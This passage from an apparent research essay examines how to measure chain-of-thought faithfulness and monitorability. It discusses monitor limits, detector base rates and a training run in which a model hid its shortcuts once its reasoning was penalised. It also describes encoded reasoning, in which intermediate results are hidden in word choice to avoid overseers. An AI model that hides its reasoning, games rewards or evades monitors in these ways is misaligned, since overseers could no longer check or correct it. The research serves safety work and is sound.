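Some changes in architecture also raise no-CoT capability. Draganover points to looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times. We expect this to help because the model can take more sequential steps before it writes a token. Looping weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text. Sufficiently long chains still do, but a looped model can handle longer chains before it needs the text.

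The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. In March 2026, however, OpenAI found that controllability was low and fell with more post-training, although it was higher in larger models. The two results may be compatible, because the November study claims only that reinforcement learning can have this effect. But it isn't safe to assume that more reinforcement learning will make reasoning either easier or harder to control.

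Other results on reinforcement learning are similarly mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability can improve as a side effect of training on tasks with checkable answers, depending on the training data. Because it defines monitorability through faithfulness, its results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that such training leads models to write in seemingly nonsensical language when the task is new to them. Koller also proves that developers can't limit this drift without limiting the model's expected reward, and takes this to suggest that monitorability can't improve without reducing performance. The proof doesn't establish that, because a monitor might learn to read the language.

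OpenAI calls its two proxies imperfect. Both measure what a model could do, which may differ from what it does. In METR's experiment, the models could decode the trivial clues without writing any reasoning, yet the detector caught nearly every use of them. A model can also omit an influence from its reasoning without deliberately controlling the text. The proxies are probably more useful as warnings that existing monitorability results may no longer hold than as substitutes for testing a monitor.

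The UK institute's results point in the same direction as OpenAI's. Taylor and colleagues report a decline in monitorability in tests of models before their release, and some of the decline was faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's definition of monitorability also includes evidence from a system's actions and outputs, so a decline does not necessarily mean that the chain of thought has become less informative.

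### Training reasoning to be informative

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that they and two colleagues proposed in October 2026. It adds a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. In the notation used earlier, the quantity is the mutual information between the reasoning C and the output A:

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C).

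The reward measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Calculating it requires no labels or monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. Training had compressed the reasoning of one, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this loss of monitorability, the method also made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses.

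Mutual information between the reasoning and the output needs no labels or monitor, but its size depends heavily on the task, which limits its use as a general measure. It can't exceed H(A), the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, the maximum is 0.69 nats. If it chooses one of them 99% of the time, the maximum is 0.06 nats, however well its reasoning explains the choice. Dividing by H(A) would put both on a scale from 0 to 1, but when H(A) is close to zero, small estimation errors would produce large changes in the score. H(A) is also difficult to estimate for essays and programs.

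High mutual information also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning explains anything. A chain of thought that consists only of "The answer is B" is as informative about the answer as a full derivation. So is a false derivation of B that a model invents after reading a hint. A private code would also be informative, as long as it reliably corresponded to the output.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Anwar and others that divides a monitor's error into an information gap, which is information in the reasoning that the monitor fails to extract, and an elicitation error, which is a failure to make the best possible judgment. Mutual information measures neither, but it could serve as a screen, since a monitor can't predict an output from reasoning that contains no information about it. Once a developer has trained a model to increase mutual information, however, a high value becomes weaker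 evidence that the model is monitorable in other respects.

### Which behavior, and which monitor?

Monitorability has a large advantage over faithfulness because researchers can often check whether a monitor is right. For example, they can examine an agent's code to find out whether the agent cheated on a task, without knowing what went on inside the model. Monitorability is also easier to measure on open-ended tasks, because a monitor has to identify only one property of a program or essay.

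But the result is specific to one behavior and one monitor, because the same text can be more monitorable for one reader than for another. Li and colleagues' jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect security analyses as incorrect. With a stricter rubric, it accepted almost none of the same analyses. A human expert who read them with the same information as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56, compared with about 0.15 for the jury).

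A developer may find this dependence acceptable because it knows which monitor it will use and can test the behaviors it is most worried about. But a good score on those gives limited assurance about behaviors nobody thought to test. An average over several behaviors would still depend on which ones the developer chose and how it weighted them.

Comparing companies is harder because outsiders would need to run the same monitor on each company's raw reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to chains of thought and publish four indicators, covering the quality of the reasoning and how well monitors can use it. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

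Monitorability scores are also hard to compare over time. If a developer upgrades its monitor along with its model, the score could stay the same even though the new model is harder to monitor, because the new monitor is better. Keeping the old monitor avoids this, but the new model may then score poorly only because the old monitor can't follow its more advanced reasoning.

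## What a general measure would have to satisfy

A monitorability score applies to one behavior and one monitor at a time. A general measure of faithfulness would have to do more, and the ways existing methods fail suggest eight conditions for it:

1. Its users know which kind of unfaithfulness it detects.
2. Its scores agree with labels from a different kind of test.
3. Accuracy, answer bias and trace length don't affect the score when the reasoning is equally faithful.
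4. A different judge would lead to the same conclusions.
5. A score means the same thing on every task and for every size of model.
6. The people who need the score have the access to calculate it.
7. Its cost grows slowly as traces get longer.
8. It still works after a developer has trained a model in ways that affect the score.

No existing method meets all eight.

### Three kinds of unfaithfulness

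Max Nadeau, in an online discussion of faithfulness tests, distinguished three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, writing the text doesn't help the model reach its answer. In hidden parallel reasoning, writing does help, but the model uses the extra computation to get intermediate results it never writes down. In encoded reasoning, or steganography, the model stores intermediate results in its word choice, where an ordinary reader can't decode them.

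All three could occur in the triangle problem. A model might remember the answer of 30 cm and then write a derivation, which is post-hoc reasoning. It might work out the third side internally while writing several sentences about what a perimeter is, which is hidden parallel reasoning. Or it might record the digits of 13 in its choices between "so" and "thus" and read them back later, which is encoded reasoning.

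Post-hoc reasoning can be harmless if it is accurate, and some hidden parallel reasoning is unavoidable. For example, a model writing a rhyming poem may choose the rhyme before it writes the rest of the line. Nadeau considers encoded reasoning the most dangerous kind because a model could use it to reason through many steps or send messages to other AI systems without overseers noticing.

Different kinds of measures could rank the same models in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought were longer when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, which might suggest that brief reasoning is more faithful. But a model trained to be brief might also learn to choose its words more carefully, which could let it hide more information in each kilobyte of text. The numbers below are invented.

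| | Brief model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Hints acknowledged | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden bits per kilobyte | 40 | 5 |
| Reasoning per question | 1 KB | 10 KB |
| Hidden bits per question | 40 | 50 |

The brief model looks more faithful on the hint test and per question, but less faithful per kilobyte, so even the choice of unit can change which model looks more faithful. There is no evidence yet that current models behave this way.

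Published results conflict over model size. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a model on each question with and without its chain of thought. They find the concepts active at the answer in both runs using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that each tend to represent one concept. They then remove these shared concepts from the run without reasoning and measure how much the answer's probability drops. A larger drop is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. By this measure, larger models within a family were more faithful overall, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks.

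The choice of questions may explain some of the conflict. Wang and colleagues keep only questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' comparison for studying model size counts each of those questions as evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

Researchers could test which kinds of unfaithfulness a measure detects by training three models, each to show a different kind, and reporting the detection rate for each. A measure that detects only post-hoc reasoning would still be useful, as long as nobody took a good score as evidence that a model wasn't encoding its reasoning.

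### Labels from a different test

If researchers train a detector on hint-test labels and grade it on more hint tests, a good grade shows only that it can reproduce hint-test labels. A better check is to fix the detector's settings and then grade it on labels produced another way, such as by editing what a model knows. One such set isn't enough because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out, each set of labels depends on how it was made. The detector should also do better than a rule that calls every wrong answer unfaithful.

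The check also has to be one that a measure can fail, as one of the metrics that Jia and colleagues tested did.

Wang and colleagues validated their measure differently, by removing random concepts that only one of the two runs had used. This had almost no effect on the answer, so the shared concepts do matter. But these concepts come from the point where the model gives its answer, and both runs give the same answer, so some of the shared concepts may just represent that answer. Removing the concept "B" from a model that is about to answer B would make B less likely even if the model had invented all its reasoning. Testing the measure on traces with known labels would show whether this is a problem.

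### Accuracy, answer bias, length and judges

A good measure may correlate with accuracy or length, because faithfulness itself could vary with them. Young, for instance, cites evidence that faithfulness decays over long chains of reasoning. To test whether accuracy or length affects a measure's score independently of faithfulness, the experimenter has to change that one factor while keeping faithfulness the same.

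Researchers can control for accuracy by calculating the AUROC separately for right and wrong answers, as Angdembay and colleagues did. They can test for answer bias by reordering the options and checking whether the score stays the same.

Researchers can test whether a measure is sensitive to length by adding a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. In the triangle trace used earlier to illustrate step removal, deleting the three steps changed the answer's probability by a total of 0.22, for a score of 0.073 when averaged over the steps. Adding "Let me work this out carefully" as a fourth step with no effect would lower the score to 0.055, even though the model would depend on its calculation just as much. Basu and Chakraborty cite another measure by which steps stop affecting the answer 70% to 85% of the way through a chain. If that is typical, any average over steps will depend partly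 on how long a model keeps writing after that point.

Judges can be tested by having two from different developers apply the same rubric and checking both against human labels. With different rubrics, one judge may score mentions and the other reliance. The two judges' scores don't need to match exactly, but if a study claims that one model is 24 points more faithful than another, changing the judge should move that difference by much less than 24 points.

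### A common scale

Young takes Lanham and colleagues' results to mean that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the reasoning together, and isn't a fixed property of the model. This doesn't rule out a common scale, since temperature also varies from room to room and 20 degrees means the same in each.

To test for a common scale, researchers could take labeled traces from several tasks and mix each task's traces so that 10%, 30% or 50% are unfaithful. On a common scale, the average score for a 30% mixture would be the same for every task and model.

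The concept-removal measure would probably fail this test because its score depends on which layer the researchers examine. The score was high in most layers of the Qwen3 models but in only a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging over all layers would therefore favor Qwen3, while taking each model's best layer might not. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results by layer, which is more informative but doesn't give a single number for comparing models.

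Unlearning may be less precise on math and code because, as Sun and colleagues point out, both reuse the same numbers and operators. Making a model less likely to write "13" may not remove its information about one triangle, and it could interfere with unrelated calculations. A score of 0.4 on math would then mean something different from 0.4 on science questions.

### When 2% of traces are unfaithful

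Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful traces and correctly clears 80% of faithful ones. If 2% of traces are unfaithful, then out of 10,000 traces:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Faithful | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,120 | 7,880 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 2,120 alarms are correct, or about 7.5%. In general, if a share π of traces is unfaithful, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and clears a share *c* of the rest, the share of correct alarms is

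π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *c*)).

The same detector would be right in about 58% of its alarms on a benchmark where 26% of traces are unfaithful, as in the current version of FaithCoT-Bench. Benchmarks need plenty of unfaithful examples to give precise results, so they can make a detector look far more reliable than it would be in use. For half of its alarms to be right when 2% of traces are unfaithful, the detector would have to correctly classify 98.4% of faithful traces instead of 80%.

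When 2% of traces are unfaithful, a flagged trace is nearly four times as likely to be unfaithful as the average trace, so the detector is useful if a more careful check follows. But it is poor at estimating how common unfaithfulness is. With these error rates, we can estimate the share of unfaithful traces from the share flagged, *f*, as (*f* − 0.2)/0.6. If the detector wrongly flags 21% of faithful traces instead of the assumed 20%, the estimate rises from 2% to 3.6%, making the model appear almost twice as unfaithful as it is.

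Those error rates also depend on the threshold. Suppose that on math problems, faithful traces have an average suspicion score of 40 and unfaithful ones 56.8, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 48.4 catches 80% of the unfaithful traces and clears 80% of the faithful ones. Now suppose that on legal questions every score is 10 points higher, perhaps because the model is less certain of its answers. The detector ranks traces equally well on both tasks, with an AUROC of 0.88, but the same threshold now clears only 44% of the faithful legal traces. If 2% of the legal traces are unfaithful, only about 3% of those it flags are unfaithful. If the scores were 10 points lower instead, the detector would miss more than half of the unfaithful traces.

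Setting a new threshold for each task requires new labels. Using the median score as the threshold avoids this, and Wang and colleagues do so for each dataset when they compare their measures. That is fine for their purpose, but a detector with this threshold would flag half the traces on every task, whether 2% or 60% of them were unfaithful.

### Access and cost

An outside evaluator would have to be able to run the measure on a developer's model and get the developer's published score, within sampling error. Most methods would currently fail this test on closed models because outsiders don't see the raw reasoning. The developer could partly solve this by running the measure on traces that an auditor supplies, including some with known labels to check that the developer ran it properly.

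Researchers can test how a measure's compute use scales by running it on traces of 20, 200 and 2,000 steps. Ideally, a trace with ten times as many steps would take at most about ten times as much compute. A measure that deletes each step in turn takes about a hundred times as much. Sun and colleagues found almost all faithfulness measures too slow to calculate during training, so they scored the traces in advance.

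Testing a random sample of 50 steps per trace would cap the number of reruns. This works well for estimating an average over many traces. But if only one step in a 200-step trace matters, the sample has a 75% chance of missing it, so sampling works much less well for judging whether a particular trace is faithful.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make a measure misleading. For example, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

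Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one pair of runs.

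The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so it was disclosing them less reliably, even though a simple count of mentions would have suggested improvement. To calculate that share, a developer needs a way to find shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, such as examining the solutions. For an essay or a business plan, there may be no such way.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct could mislead too. Suppose a detector caught 80% of the responses with unmentioned shortcuts and cleared 80% of the rest throughout the run. About 34% of its alarms would have been correct at the start and 70% at the end, only because more responses had unmentioned shortcuts. A developer who tracked the share of false alarms might have thought the detector was improving.

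To test robustness, researchers could train copies of a model to improve a measure's score and compare the score with independent labels throughout training. Most measures would probably fail eventually, so the useful result is how much training it takes. The Argon run suggests testing indirect pressure as well, since nobody in that run was trying to change a faithfulness score.

Pres and colleagues want developers to train on faithfulness tests deliberately. In one version, the experimenter changes the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behavior changes as the reasoning implied. This is a sensible training goal, but a high score afterward may only show that the training worked on that test, so the developer would need a different measure that wasn't used in training.

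### Conditions that conflict

Causal evidence is hard to get with black-box access. In an earlier version of their paper, Barez and colleagues call for causal validation through methods such as activation patching. They also suggest testing whether a written statement matters by replacing it with its opposite and checking whether the answer stays the same. Outsiders can usually do neither with a closed model. They can show that a hint affected the answer by changing the prompt, but they can't show that a written step did.

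The replacement test also conflicts with the requirement that the measure be independent of accuracy, because strong models can often answer without their written steps. Researchers could use only tasks that require those steps, but then the measure would no longer be general. Labels involve a similar trade-off. Researchers are surest of a model's reason when they planted it themselves, but those cases are the least like ordinary use.

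Transparency conflicts with robustness to training. Outsiders need the full details of a measure to check a developer's results, but a developer who has the details can train on them. Publishing the method and keeping the test questions secret would help, although a model could still learn the general style of the test.

### One score or several

Basu and Chakraborty argue for a single score. They say that applying the same measure to many models, including closed ones, revealed patterns that studies of a few models could not. They object that rival methods need model weights, answer probabilities or repeated sampling (100 samples in one case). A single score also gives developers less room to report only their most flattering results.

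Researchers have run hint tests on many closed models, so the paper is wrong to claim that no other metric can be used on them. It also describes its method as single-pass, although the method needs at least two reruns per sentence. Its score penalizes models for being able to answer without help, and this error would recur wherever the score was used.

Sun and colleagues argue for several measures because training on one didn't reliably improve the others. They also found little overlap between the traces that improved most on text-editing measures and those that improved most on unlearning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also recommends evaluating the measures together, but it draws on the same experiments, so it isn't separate evidence. Wang and colleagues provide some support. Although their measures all use the same activations, only 54% of traces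 with above-median concept overlap also had an above-median causal effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Sun and colleagues report that about 95% of the traces that pass the unlearning test also count as faithful by text-editing measures, which seems to favor a single underlying property. But this figure is hard to interpret unless we know what share of all traces pass the text-editing measures. If 90% do, then 95% is only slightly more than we would expect if the two kinds of test were unrelated.

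The results from a battery of measures are hard to combine. Suppose five detectors each flag 80% of unfaithful traces and 20% of faithful ones, and their errors are independent. If a single flag is enough to count a trace as unfaithful, the battery will wrongly flag 67% of faithful traces. If all five detectors must flag it, the battery will catch only 33% of unfaithful traces. Requiring all five makes even less sense when the detectors test for different kinds of unfaithfulness, because a trace with encoded reasoning may pass every test for post-hoc reasoning.

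Running every available test isn't a good answer either. The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that several of them put models in unnatural situations that don't reflect the kinds of faithfulness people care about. A fixed set of tests can also miss behavior nobody has thought to test for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

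For now, there is a stronger case for several measures than for a single one, provided that developers choose them in advance and report each result separately. Combining them into one score would make sense if they ranked models in the same order once researchers controlled for accuracy and length, but existing evidence suggests that they would not.
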